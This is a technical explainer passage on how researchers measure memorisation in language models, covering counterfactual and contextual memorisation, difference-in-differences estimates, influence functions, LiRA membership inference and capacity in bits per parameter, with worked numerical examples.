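The most serious doubt about the experiment of Zhang and colleagues comes from its 60 epochs of training. Developers commonly train large models for a single epoch, but an IN model here saw the text x 60 times. Scores on RealNews grew with the number of epochs, and for about 59% of documents they rose at every stage measured. Accuracy on held-out text began to fall after about five epochs, so part of the final difference between IN and OUT models may come from OUT models getting worse at unseen text rather than from memorisation of x. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this problem in their measure of contextual memorisation by using the lowest loss that a model reaches on a text without training on it as the baseline.

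Evidence about a single epoch comes from a study of membership inference, the task of guessing whether a model trained on a given text. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They scored each text by comparing one model's loss on it with the losses of IN and OUT models. They report how often a text the model trained on scores higher than one it did not train on; random guessing would give 50%.

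After one epoch on an amount of data suited to the model's size, the figure was below 70% for every size tested and 55% for the largest model. More epochs made the task easier. A model with 44 million parameters reached 62% after seeing all of its data once, but 74% after seeing half of the data twice. For most texts, then, the difference between IN and OUT models after one epoch is small compared with the ordinary variation between training runs. A minority of texts may still have large scores, and these models are far smaller than those from which researchers have extracted long passages of books. Even so, the scores of Zhang and colleagues are best read as a ranking of which texts are prone to memorisation, and are a poor guide to how much a large model memorises in one epoch.

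Hayes and colleagues also found that texts seen late in training were easier to recognise as members than those seen early, and that the guess about a particular text often depended on the random seed, which sets the order of the data. Averaging over many models removes such differences, so someone studying one network should compare that network with the OUT models. In the table of eight models, model 4 gains less from the news report than the other IN models, but its accuracy of 0.54 is still well above the best OUT model's 0.38. Four OUT models are too few for a firm conclusion, but with 300 trained in the same way as model 4, a researcher could say with some confidence that model 4 holds information it got from the report.

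## Estimating the effect of one example without training hundreds of models

Estimating counterfactual memorisation from only two models, one trained with the text and one without it, takes less compute, but the estimate is usually too noisy to use. Changing one example changes the parameters slightly at that step, so every later update starts from slightly different parameters. These differences grow during training, and by the end the two models differ a little on every text, including texts unrelated to the example.

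Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained pairs of small GPT-2 models on data that differed in a single 194-token passage. Fifty steps after a model saw a passage, its loss on that passage was about 0.04 nats lower than the other model's (one nat is about 1.44 bits). By the end of training, the gap varied between pairs with a standard deviation of about 0.02 nats for one passage and 0.07 for another, judging by the smallest effects they could detect. Comparing a single pair could therefore easily miss an effect of 0.04 nats or suggest one that does not exist.

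Researchers have several substitutes for training hundreds of models. Most of them estimate something other than the effect of one text on one model.

### Difference-in-differences

Partway through a single pass over its training data, a model has trained on some texts and not on others. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) uses this to estimate memorisation from the saved checkpoints of one run, with a method from econometrics called difference-in-differences.

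Let g be the step at which the model trains on a batch of texts, and let Y_c be the average log-probability that the model gives a group of texts at checkpoint c. The estimate is

memorisation of the batch at checkpoint c = [Y_c(batch) − Y_g₋₁(batch)] − [Y_c(held-out) − Y_g₋₁(held-out)]

The first bracket is how much the model has improved on the batch since just before training on it. The second is how much it has improved on held-out texts over the same period, an improvement that can only come from learning from other data.

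Suppose the average log-probability per token rises from −3.00 to −2.90 on the batch and from −3.10 to −3.04 on the held-out texts. The estimate is 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04 nats. Comparing the two groups only at the later checkpoint would give 0.14 nats, because the batch was easier from the start.

The method relies mainly on the parallel-trends assumption that, without training on the batch, the model would have improved on it by the same amount as on the held-out texts. This holds on average if the texts were assigned to the two groups at random. It could fail if, for example, the batch were mostly code and the held-out texts mostly prose, since models may improve on the two at different rates. Lesci and colleagues also assume that training on a batch has no effect before it happens.

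The estimate describes one network, whereas the scores of Zhang and colleagues average over many. But it is an average over a batch. Nobody can observe how much the model would have improved on a single text if it had not trained on that text, and the held-out average is a poor guide.

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones. The available checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so the researchers treated all the texts used for training between two checkpoints as one group. Even their estimates of immediate memorisation therefore include some forgetting.

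Immediate memorisation was stronger in larger models and roughly followed the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. It then faded, and levelled off after about 25,000 steps. The smallest model showed no lasting memorisation. By the end of the first pass through the data, the effect of many groups was no longer statistically significant, and the most recent groups had the largest effects. The pattern over time in the 410-million-parameter model had a correlation of 0.80 with that in the largest model, so a fairly small model can be useful for predicting when a larger one will memorise.

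### Inserting texts at random

Researchers who train their own models can randomly choose which texts to include. Wei, Godbole and colleagues did this in *HUBBLE* with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For each combination, they trained a standard model and a "perturbed" one with book passages, biographies, court cases, chats and test questions inserted into its data. They first removed 7,540 documents that matched the texts they planned to insert.

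The researchers randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Because the assignment was random, the texts with zero copies are as difficult on average as the others and can serve as controls. Comparing texts within one perturbed model therefore estimates the average effect of a given number of copies on a given kind of text. The inserted texts made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set. When the researchers trained further models with only one category of insertions each, the results hardly changed, so the categories did not interfere much with each other.

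Wei and colleagues report two main findings, which they call dilution and ordering. With the number of copies of a text held fixed, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised it less than models trained on 100 billion. When the copies appeared only in the first quarter of training, the final model did not memorise them, whereas putting them all in the last quarter produced more memorisation than spreading them out. Forgetting may explain both findings. In a larger training set, the copies are further apart and more text follows each one, so the model has more opportunity to forget.

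Inserting a passage once had little detectable effect. In the 8-billion-parameter model with the larger training set, a test based on loss ranked an obscure book passage inserted once above one that was never inserted in 54% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. This rose to 73% with 16 copies and nearly 100% with 64.

Each WinoGrande question is a sentence with a gap that the model fills with one of two candidates. Many of these sentences have a near-twin in which a small change reverses the answer. Wei and colleagues found that perturbed models did worse on the twins of inserted sentences than on unseen sentences. The models seem to have learned to associate the answer with the original wording without learning how to work it out.

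### Influence functions

An influence function estimates from the finished model how its parameters would change if one training example were missing. For a model with parameters θ and N training examples, the parameters without example x are approximately

θ₋ₓ ≈ θ + (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient, which describes how much the loss on x changes with a small change in each parameter. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the average training loss curves around θ. At the end of ideal training, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero. The formula removes the gradient of x and estimates the parameters at which the remaining gradients would sum to zero.

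For example, suppose a model has one parameter, and training sets it to the average of the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, which is 4. With half the squared error as the loss, the curvature is 1 and the gradient for the last number is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula predicts that without the 10 the parameter would be 4 − 6/5 = 2.8, while the average of the other four numbers is 2.5. With thousands of numbers, the formula's error would normally be tiny.

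The new parameters can also be used to estimate how the loss on any text changes. When that text is x itself, the estimated change is called the self-influence of x, a term *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions* (2024) uses when the training and test points are the same. Self-influence is meant to approximate counterfactual memorisation, with loss as the measure of performance.

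The approximation works for simple models. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) compared it with retraining for a logistic regression model that classified images of handwritten digits, and the predicted and real changes matched closely. But the derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, and neither is normally true of a language model.

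Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that influence functions do not approximate retraining without the example in neural networks. They traced most of the mismatch to three causes:

- Retraining starts from random parameters, while the formula starts from the trained ones, and a network has many possible end points.
- To make the calculation stable, researchers add a damping term to the Hessian, which keeps the estimated parameters close to the original ones.
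- Developers usually stop before training has converged, so part of what changes in a retrained model comes from further training and not from the missing example.

The remaining errors, from the linear approximation and from solving the equations inexactly, were much smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions fairly accurately estimate a different effect, namely what would happen if someone adjusted the finished network to do worse on x while keeping its parameters and other predictions as close as possible to what they were. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, which examined the dialogue about being shut down, also sets out to estimate this effect. Its results for the model with 52 billion parameters therefore measure the sensitivity of a finished model, not what training without a given document would have produced.

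For a researcher studying one finished network, low estimated self-influence is poor evidence that a text was not memorised. If the network predicts a text almost perfectly, the gradient of the loss on that text is close to zero. Its estimated self-influence is then also close to zero, even if the model could never have predicted the text without training on it. The Gretzky quotation and a fully memorised canary could therefore both get very low scores.

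### Comparing one model with IN and OUT models

The Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, tests whether a particular model trained on a text x. It uses the same IN and OUT models as counterfactual memorisation but does not subtract their averages. The researcher fits a curve, typically a bell curve, to the losses of each group on x and compares their heights at the loss s of the model under test:

Λ(x) = p_IN(s) / p_OUT(s)

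A high ratio means the model behaves more like those that trained on x. The same calculation works with accuracy. In the invented table of eight models, the IN models averaged 0.60 on the news report and the OUT models 0.35. Suppose a ninth model scores 0.45, which is closer to the OUT average. The OUT models vary less, however, and fitting a bell curve to each group gives a ratio of about 29 in favour of the ninth model having trained on the report.

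If we know that the text was in the training data, the ratio can indicate whether this particular model still shows the effect of training on it. LiRA doesn't reduce the training needed to test the first model, because it needs many others for comparison, but a researcher can reuse those comparison models to test any number of models from the same training procedure.

In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, a revision of the study of 4,000 models described earlier, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) measured how often the verdict on a text depends on the random seed. They trained a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same set of about 500,000 texts, with a different seed each time. In every run, a member scored higher than a non-member in about 75% of comparisons. But at a false-positive rate of 2%, the verdicts on about 18%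 of members were split so evenly across the 127 models that they could not be distinguished from coin tosses.

Some of this inconsistency may reflect real differences between the networks, since each was trained on the texts in a different order. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) likewise finds that LiRA's scores rank examples usefully overall, but that the small group ranked highest is unstable.

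Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, needed to train only one new model for their main comparison. The Allen Institute for AI has released the data, training order and checkpoints of its model OLMo 2 1B. Banaei and colleagues repeated the last 50 billion tokens of its training with the same data in the same order, but replaced about 0.2% of the chunks with documents of their own. The original OLMo 2 1B served as the model trained without those documents. They inserted one document from each of 7,814 pairs matched for source, length and difficulty, choosing between the two by coin toss.

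In 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, the document inserted once into the training data gained an average of 0.0221 nats per token more in log-probability than the partner left out. That difference makes a 50-token passage about three times as probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, but the two groups overlapped substantially. With one threshold for all kinds of document, the test identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. For a collection of documents, as few as 13 pairs were usually enough to show that the model had trained on it.

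The random order of the data added little noise in this experiment. Two of the institute's runs with different orders differed on unseen text by a standard deviation of only 0.0075 nats per token, perhaps because both started from the same checkpoint and had only a short stage left to run. A larger problem was that training on the inserted documents also improved predictions on related ones. ArXiv papers that Banaei and colleagues had left out gained 0.042 nats per token, almost twice the 0.023 that came from training on a particular paper. Without the matched partners, most of the apparent memorisation of an arXiv paper would have come from other papers. The partners correct for this on average, but the gain from related documents varied too much to correct for it reliably in any single document.

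### One passage, measured directly

Speck and Shepard avoided most of these problems by controlling the training process exactly. They trained 32 GPT-2 models, four versions for each of eight random seeds, with 124 million parameters each, on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text. The four versions for each seed had bit-for-bit identical parameters until step 200 of 9,536. At that step, they replaced one of the 256 rows in the batch in three of the versions and left the fourth unchanged.

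The replacement rows differed only in a 194-token passage. One passage was a true account of Jimmie Nicol, who briefly stood in for Ringo Starr as the Beatles' drummer. Another described an invented session pianist called Gizmo Harrington, and the third consisted of random characters. Speck and Shepard measured how well the models had learned the Harrington passage by comparing models trained on it with models trained on the Nicol passage instead, and did the reverse for the Nicol passage.

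| Passage | Gain after 50 steps (nats) | Gain at the end (nats) | Smallest gain they could reliably detect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented pianist | 0.039 | 0.0095 | 0.025 |
| Real drummer | 0.044 | −0.0093 | 0.079 |

After 50 steps, the gain was positive for all eight seeds with both passages. At the end of training, neither gain was statistically distinguishable from zero. For the invented pianist, this is good evidence that the effect had shrunk, since the experiment would probably have detected a gain as large as the original one. The evidence is much weaker for the drummer, because even the original gain of 0.044 would have been hard to detect. Both passages could still have had a small effect.

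A simple comparison with the untouched models could have made a passage appear to have an effect it did not have. At the end of training, models that had never been trained on one of the passages still differed from the untouched models on it by 0.052 nats, in the same direction for all eight seeds. Speck and Shepard attribute this to drift shared by the altered runs. The other 830 tokens of the replacement row may also have contributed, since they were in all the altered runs and none of the untouched ones.

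Changes in the parameters were no better evidence of what a model had stored. By the end, the distance between the parameters of an altered run and those of its unaltered counterpart was 44% of the distance between runs with different seeds. This distance was almost the same for the two English passages and the random characters. The parameters still differed greatly long after the measurable effect on the passage had faded.

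These were small models, and each saw the passage once, very early in training. Results from Pythia suggest that a larger model would have kept more. Banaei and colleagues followed their inserted documents through successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 and found that forgetting depended heavily on when the documents were inserted.

| Point of insertion | Gain at the next checkpoint (nats per token) | Share left at the end |
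|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.084 | 21% |
| After update 20,000 | 0.022 | 82% |

Multiplying across each row gives a final gain of about 0.018 in both cases. The early documents had a large effect that mostly faded, while the late ones had a small effect that mostly lasted. Someone who tested only the finished model would conclude that timing hardly mattered and might think the model had forgotten nothing. These differences cancelled out because the learning rate fell steadily to zero during this stage. They might not under a different schedule, so the advice of Wei and colleagues to put sensitive text early may not work equally well for every training procedure.

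Much of the effect can also survive further training. When Banaei and colleagues put both models through the official procedure that turns OLMo 2 into a chat assistant, 89% of the average effect remained.

A counterfactual memorisation score therefore depends on when in training it is measured, as well as on the text and the model. Training on a passage can cause a clear improvement that disappears a few thousand steps later, and both measurements are correct. A researcher who wants to know what a network has stored needs the measurement from the checkpoint under study.

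## Memorisation in bits: what the model knows beyond general knowledge

Counterfactual memorisation measures how much better models predict a text after training on it. Morris and colleagues (2026), in *How much can language models memorize?*, instead measure how much information a finished model holds about the text. They define a model as having memorised a text to the extent that using the model lets someone encode the text in fewer bits. A good general model of language would provide part of that reduction. They count this part as generalisation and the rest as unintended memorisation.

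### Entropy and code length

Suppose a weather station sends one message a day: sun with probability 1/2, cloud with 1/4, and rain or snow with 1/8 each. A code that gives every message the same length needs two bits. The station can save space by sending 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for snow, which takes 1.75 bits on average. No code has a lower average, and this minimum is the entropy of the messages:

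H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The best code gives a message of probability p a length of about −log₂ p bits. A language model's total loss on a text, in bits, is also −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives the text. A sender and receiver who both have the model can therefore use it to compress the text to about that many bits.

The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the average number of bits needed to encode X when the sender and receiver already know Y. The saving, H(X) − H(X | Y), is the mutual information I(X; Y).

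### Information about the data beyond the distribution

The statistical definition comes from Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* Let X be the training data, M the trained model and P the distribution that produced the data. Imagine an observer who knows P completely but has not seen X. The memorised information is the amount by which the model reduces this observer's uncertainty about the data:

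I(X; M | P) = H(X | P) − H(X | M, P)

Suppose the data are 1,000 sentences that each give a numbered customer's random nine-digit code. The observer knows the wording and that the codes are random, so each sentence leaves about 29.9 bits of uncertainty. A model that learned only the wording does not reduce this uncertainty and scores zero, while one that stored every code removes all of it and scores about 29,900 bits.

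Morris and colleagues use the same quantity, I(X; M | P), to measure unintended memorisation. They define generalisation as the total information minus this quantity, I(X; M) − I(X; M | P).

Brown and colleagues asked whether an accurate model has to store such information, extending Feldman's long-tail argument from the labels of rare examples to their content. In one of their tasks, each category fixes some positions in a long string of bits and leaves the others random. A learner that has seen only one string from a category can't tell which positions are fixed, so it has to store nearly the whole string to recognise another string from that category.

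They proved that on such tasks, any algorithm with close to the best possible accuracy stores a constant fraction of the bits in its training data, even though most are irrelevant to the task. For some of the tasks, someone who knew P could write down an exponentially smaller model that was almost as accurate. Memorisation becomes less necessary once the learner has several examples of each category. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025), which builds on this work, also links the need to memorise to having only one relevant example.

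The theorem does not show whether an attacker could extract the stored bits. In an experiment with small classifiers, however, simple attacks recovered on average more than 97% of the bits of examples that were the only ones in their category.

### From a distribution to a single text

Entropy is an average over everything a source might produce, so it is not defined for one particular news report. For single texts, Morris and colleagues use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the text. Let K(x | θ) be that length when the program can also consult a model θ. With a reference model θ that stands for general knowledge, and a target model θ̂ under test,

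unintended memorisation of x = K(x | θ) − K(x | θ, θ̂)

One example is a question that asks for 2 to the power 100, followed by the answer. The answer has 31 digits, which would take about 103 bits to encode if each digit were a blind guess. A reference model that can do arithmetic can predict all the digits, so the first term is already small and the target model can save very few additional bits. A correct answer therefore does not count as memorised, even if the training data contain that exact question.

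No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Morris and colleagues estimate it from probabilities. The first term becomes −log₂ p_ref(x), the reference model's total loss on the text. For the second term, the encoder has both models and uses whichever gives the text the higher probability. The estimate is therefore

log₂ [p_target(x) / p_ref(x)], or zero if the reference model gives the higher probability

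The table applies this to the invented sentence "The clinic in Marlow moved to 48 Finch Lane in June."

| Part of the sentence | Reference model | Bits | Target model | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic in | 1/1,024 | 10 | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| Marlow | 1/4,096 | 12 | 1/128 | 7 |
| moved to | 1/32 | 5 | 1/32 | 5 |
| 48 Finch Lane | 1/1,048,576 | 20 | 1/8 | 3 |
| in June. | 1/32 | 5 | 1/32 | 5 |
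| Whole sentence | | 52 | | 30 |

Unintended memorisation is 52 − 30 = 22 bits, so the target model gives the sentence about four million times the probability that the reference model does. The address accounts for 17 of these bits. If the sentence has 14 tokens and the vocabulary has 32,768, a code that treats all tokens alike needs 14 × 15 = 210 bits. The reference model needs 158 fewer, and this reduction counts as generalisation.

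The estimate can miss a memorised detail because the encoder picks one model for the whole text. Suppose the target model were smaller and needed 25 more bits for the ordinary wording. Its total would be 55 bits, more than the reference model's 52, so the estimate would be zero even though the target model still saved 17 bits on the address. Scoring the address separately would reveal that saving.

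### How many bits fit in a parameter

Measuring memorisation on random data, as with canaries, needs no reference model because general knowledge doesn't help predict the data. Every bit that a model saves when encoding its random training strings is therefore memorised.

Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models on random strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each string carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As they gave a model more strings, the total memorised bits grew and then levelled off. They take this maximum as the model's capacity, which was about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with a million parameters could therefore hold about 5,100 of these strings. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the space in a parameter does not hold training data in a form the model can use.

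Other researchers have measured capacity with different kinds of random data. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, used invented facts that link a subject to an object and looked for the smallest model that could learn every fact. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to short inputs with random labels. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, used 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits, some of which appeared far more often than others.

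| Study | What the models had to memorise | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Strings of random tokens | about 3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, 1,560 or more | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | about 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary sequences | about 0.5 to 1 |

Some of the spread comes from different counting rules. Nguyen and colleagues credit a model with all 100 bits of a sequence if it predicts at least 90% of them correctly, and with none otherwise. Basareh and colleagues require every fact to be right.

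Basareh and colleagues object that Morris and colleagues tuned few training settings and fixed the number of training steps. With a fixed number of steps, a model sees each string half as often when the dataset doubles, so the total memorised could level off before the model is full because it has seen each string too few times. Earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, which Basareh and colleagues cite, found about 2 bits per parameter when a model saw each fact 1,000 times and about 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times. But Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 exposures and got a figure lower than 3.6 bits per parameter when they counted every parameter. The objection gives good reason to treat 3.6 as the result of one kind of model and training, but it does not show that the true figure is higher.

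### Ordinary text

On real text, Morris and colleagues found that unintended memorisation grew with the dataset until it filled the model's capacity. With still more data, unintended memorisation fell and the models began to generalise. One explanation is that a model with spare capacity can lower its loss by storing each text separately, whereas a full model gains more from learning regularities that help with many texts. This order does not always hold, since Song and Ye's small networks often generalised immediately on arithmetic problems they had ample capacity to memorise.

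The capacity figure limits how much of a large training set a model can store. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters holds at most 3.6 billion bits. Spread evenly over a trillion training tokens, this capacity provides 0.18 bits for each 50-token passage, far too little to reproduce it. If a reference model needs 3 bits per token to encode such a passage, storing it completely takes 150 bits. The billion-parameter model could then store at most 24 million passages, or about 0.12% of the training data. If a model of this size reproduces passages from its training data, it must therefore hold far more information about those passages than about most others, and an average over the dataset would not reveal which ones they are.

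Morris and colleagues also tested extraction on training text and held-out text, after removing duplicates. As the dataset grew, the extraction rate on training text fell until it matched the rate on held-out text. They conclude that on large, deduplicated datasets, successful extraction comes from generalisation, though Cooper and colleagues dispute what this implies about using extraction as evidence of memorisation. Equal rates are consistent with the model storing very few bits per passage. But the rates are averages, so a handful of memorised passages would hardly change them. The result also does not apply to text that appears many times in the training data.

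### What the reference model already knows

In the experiments with random strings, the researchers know P exactly. Nobody knows P for natural text, so a reference model is used to approximate it, and that model can assign a text too high or too low a probability.

The reference model may have memorised the text itself. Suppose it had also trained on the clinic's web page and needed only 4 bits for the address. Its total would drop from 52 bits to 36, and the target model's unintended memorisation would drop from 22 bits to 6, although the target model had not changed. The Gretzky quotation would score close to zero for the same reason if the reference model were trained on web pages.

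A weak reference model causes the opposite error, because the target model's greater ability shows up in the score as memorisation. For example, if the reference model cannot work out powers of two, a target model that correctly calculates 2 to the power 100 appears to have memorised up to 103 bits.

The OUT models of counterfactual memorisation also provide a baseline, but it differs from Morris and colleagues' reference model. Cooper and colleagues point out that tests based on such models assume that the tested model, had it not trained on the text either, would be another draw from the same family. Morris and colleagues' reference model need not belong to that family. For real text, they used a large model trained on far more data to approximate the general distribution as closely as possible.

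The two baselines can lead to opposite conclusions. A small model that cannot do arithmetic may have stored the 31 digits of 2 to the power 100 from one training page. Its OUT models fail on the answer, so its counterfactual memorisation is high. But the small model's unintended memorisation is zero, because a large reference model can calculate the answer. That zero follows from the definition and would remain even if the Kolmogorov complexities were known exactly. Unintended memorisation measures only what a model holds beyond general knowledge, so it excludes a literal copy of something that general knowledge also supplies. The OUT models are therefore more useful for finding out whether the small model stored the digits or calculated them.

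If a researcher uses an OUT model as the reference, the estimate is the difference in loss between two models, which is close to a counterfactual score measured in bits. The estimate then also includes the noise from comparing two training runs.

### Where the bits are and what form they take

A total in bits does not show what kind of thing a model has learned. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) distinguishes between structure in data that an observer with limited computing power can learn and content that remains unpredictable to that observer. Uniformly random data have almost no structure but a lot of unpredictable content. Unintended memorisation can include both. In the knitting example, the saved bits could come from stored sentences or from a working knowledge of the notation.

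Basareh and colleagues' experiments with symmetric facts illustrate the same problem. If one person is another's sibling, the reverse also holds, so a model can store half the facts and infer the rest. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, models needed the same width for symmetric facts as for unrelated ones, as if they had stored both directions. After fuller tuning, much narrower models were enough. The wider and the narrower models all answered every training question correctly, so those answers alone would not show which used the symmetry.

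Counting bits can occasionally show that part of a model is too small to hold everything the model learned. In the largest of these experiments, a model learned 49,920 random facts, about 700,000 bits in all. Only 4,617 of its roughly 321,000 parameters were outside the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each word in the vocabulary. Even at 32 bits each, those 4,617 parameters could hold less than 150,000 bits, so most of the information must have been in the table.

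Finding where a network stores memorised information usually requires intervening on the network. Nguyen and colleagues trained one-layer models on one set of random sequences and then on a second set, after which the models had forgotten the first. They restored the earlier weights of the feed-forward part, which processes each position separately, and kept the later weights of the attention part, which carries information between positions. The hybrid predicted the first set better than chance without further training, so the feed-forward weights held at least some of the information about particular sequences.

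## Where the definitions disagree on the same model

A passage can count as memorised by a model under one definition but not under another. The clearest case is text that occurs many times in the training data.

### Repeated text

Zhang and colleagues searched about two million RealNews documents for near-duplicates, defined as documents with an edit similarity above 0.7 (identical texts score 1). About 38,000 documents had at least one. Among these, the correlation between the number of near-duplicates and the counterfactual memorisation score was −0.39, so documents with more near-duplicates tended to score lower. Extraction tests show the opposite trend, since models are more likely to reproduce a text the more often it occurs in training.

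The scores fall because leaving out a document does not leave out its copies. Each training subset was a random quarter of the documents, so an OUT model had missed all k near-duplicates of a document with probability 0.75ᵏ. Suppose a model predicts 90% of the tokens correctly if it has seen at least one copy and 30% if it has seen none. Then

IN average = 0.90

OUT average = 0.90 − 0.60 × 0.75ᵏ

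The score is the difference, 0.60 × 0.75ᵏ, where k is the number of near-duplicates. It is 0.60 for a document with none, 0.45 with one, 0.19 with four and 0.03 with ten. But training on the whole dataset includes every copy, so more near-duplicates make extraction no harder and usually easier.

Removing duplicates from the training data does not necessarily remove this effect. Zhang and colleagues compared C4 with a version from which a deduplication program had removed about 3% of the documents, and found no significant difference in the distribution of scores. The program had missed many template pages because they differed just enough from one another. Four pages from a school alumni site, identical except for a person's name and a school, scored between 0.02 and 0.04.

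Meeus and colleagues measured both quantities on the same thousand GPT-Neo models, each fine-tuned on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. A thousand of the records were unique. The other 500 were 100 original records and four copies of each, with one token of the answer in each copy replaced by a random one. To test extraction, they gave a fine-tuned model the question and used BLEU to measure how much its greedy answer overlapped with the true one.

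| | Unique records | Records with four near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence (average fall in loss from training on the record) | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Overlap of the model's answer with the true answer (BLEU) | 0.070 | 0.363 |

Records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence of unique records and five times the overlap. The overlap was not verbatim extraction. When asked where the name "Chilean sea bass" came from, the model reproduced most of a paragraph about a fish wholesaler who wanted a name for the American market, but it got the wholesaler's name and the date wrong.

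Self-influence fell less than the calculation for RealNews would suggest. When each model trains on half of the data, only one OUT model in 16 has seen none of the four near-duplicates. If a model learned everything from one copy, self-influence would have been about 0.09. The measured value was 0.495, which suggests that additional copies lowered the loss further. Also, four of the five versions each contain a random token that a model can learn only from that version.

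Meeus and colleagues conclude that self-influence alone can severely underestimate the risks of memorisation. They are right when self-influence is used to judge what a model might output, but the low value is still a correct measure of how much one version of a record contributes.

### Contextual memorisation

Ghosh and colleagues found that the definitions can disagree about repeated strings even when the OUT model has seen no copies of them. Their own measure, contextual memorisation, changes the baseline used in counterfactual memorisation.

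Let L_in(e) be a model's loss on a string after e epochs of training on data that include it, and L_out(e) the loss after e epochs on the same data without it. The two scores at epoch e are

counterfactual score = [L_out(e) − L_in(e)] / L_out(e)

contextual score = [min L_out − L_in(e)] / min L_out

where min L_out is the lowest value of L_out in any epoch. A string counts as memorised once the score is above zero. Both scores are averages over several samples of training data.

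The minimum matters because L_out usually falls and then rises. At first the model learns the language from the other strings, which also improves its predictions on the string left out of training. Later it starts to memorise the other strings, and its predictions on the left-out string get worse. Ghosh and colleagues treat the lowest point as the best a model can do on the string without training on it. The table uses invented losses to show how the scores work.

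| Epoch | L_in | L_out | Counterfactual score | Contextual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 1.50 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Contextual memorisation is a stricter measure than counterfactual memorisation. Each score equals 1 − L_in(e)/baseline. The counterfactual score uses L_out(e) as its baseline, and the contextual score uses min L_out, which is never higher. The contextual score is therefore never higher than the counterfactual one, and contextual memorisation never starts earlier. The first version of *Rethinking Memorization Measures and their Implications in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) includes a real example in which counterfactual memorisation starts at epoch 4 and contextual memorisation at epoch 6.

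Between those epochs, the model does better on the string than a model that has not trained on it, but no better than that second model eventually will. An attacker might already be able to tell that the string was in the training data, the risk that Ghosh and colleagues associate with the counterfactual measure. They designed the contextual measure to detect over-fitting to a single string, and they decline to say which measure is better overall.

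The two measures differ most after many epochs, as in Zhang and colleagues' 60-epoch experiment. If a model makes a single pass over its data and L_out falls throughout, L_out is lowest at the end of training, so the two scores are equal then.

A contextual score of zero means that a model could have reached this loss on the string by learning from the other strings. The model being tested may still have stored the string.

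### Three strings from an artificial language

Ghosh and colleagues generated their training data from formal grammars so that they would know exactly how predictable each string was. A formal grammar is a set of rules for replacing symbols with other symbols until only ordinary tokens remain, which here are mostly digits. In one grammar, the symbol A7 becomes either "3 1 2" or "1 2 3", and higher-level symbols expand into lower-level ones in one of two orders. Producing a string of 72 digits takes 36 such choices.

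Two of the languages share these rules and differ only in the probabilities. In the high-entropy language, both options are equally likely at every choice, so each of the 2³⁶ possible strings has a probability of about one in 69 billion. In the low-entropy language, one option at each choice has a probability of 0.95, so the most common string has a probability of 0.95³⁶, or about 16%. A sample of 1,024 strings would contain it about 160 times.

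Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the low-entropy language and followed three strings of different frequency. For each string, they trained one model on data that contained all its occurrences and another on data that contained none. They also applied a loss threshold as a stand-in for extraction-style measures, counting a string as memorised when its training loss dropped below 0.2. The table gives the epoch at which memorisation started under each measure. The counterfactual and contextual figures come from the first version of the paper.

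| String | Loss below 0.2 | Counterfactual | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent | 6 | 29 | after 35 |
| Middle | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Least frequent | 12 | 2 | 6 |

The threshold puts the most frequent string first, while the other two measures put it last. Ghosh and colleagues explain that a frequent string shares more of its rules with the other strings, so a model can predict it well without having seen it. The OUT data contained no copies that could explain the difference.

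A model that had learned the grammar's rules and probabilities perfectly but stored no strings would have a loss of only about 0.03 nats per token on the most common string, well below the 0.2 threshold. To count as contextually memorised, the string needs a training loss below the lowest a model could reach by learning from the other strings, which is already close to zero.

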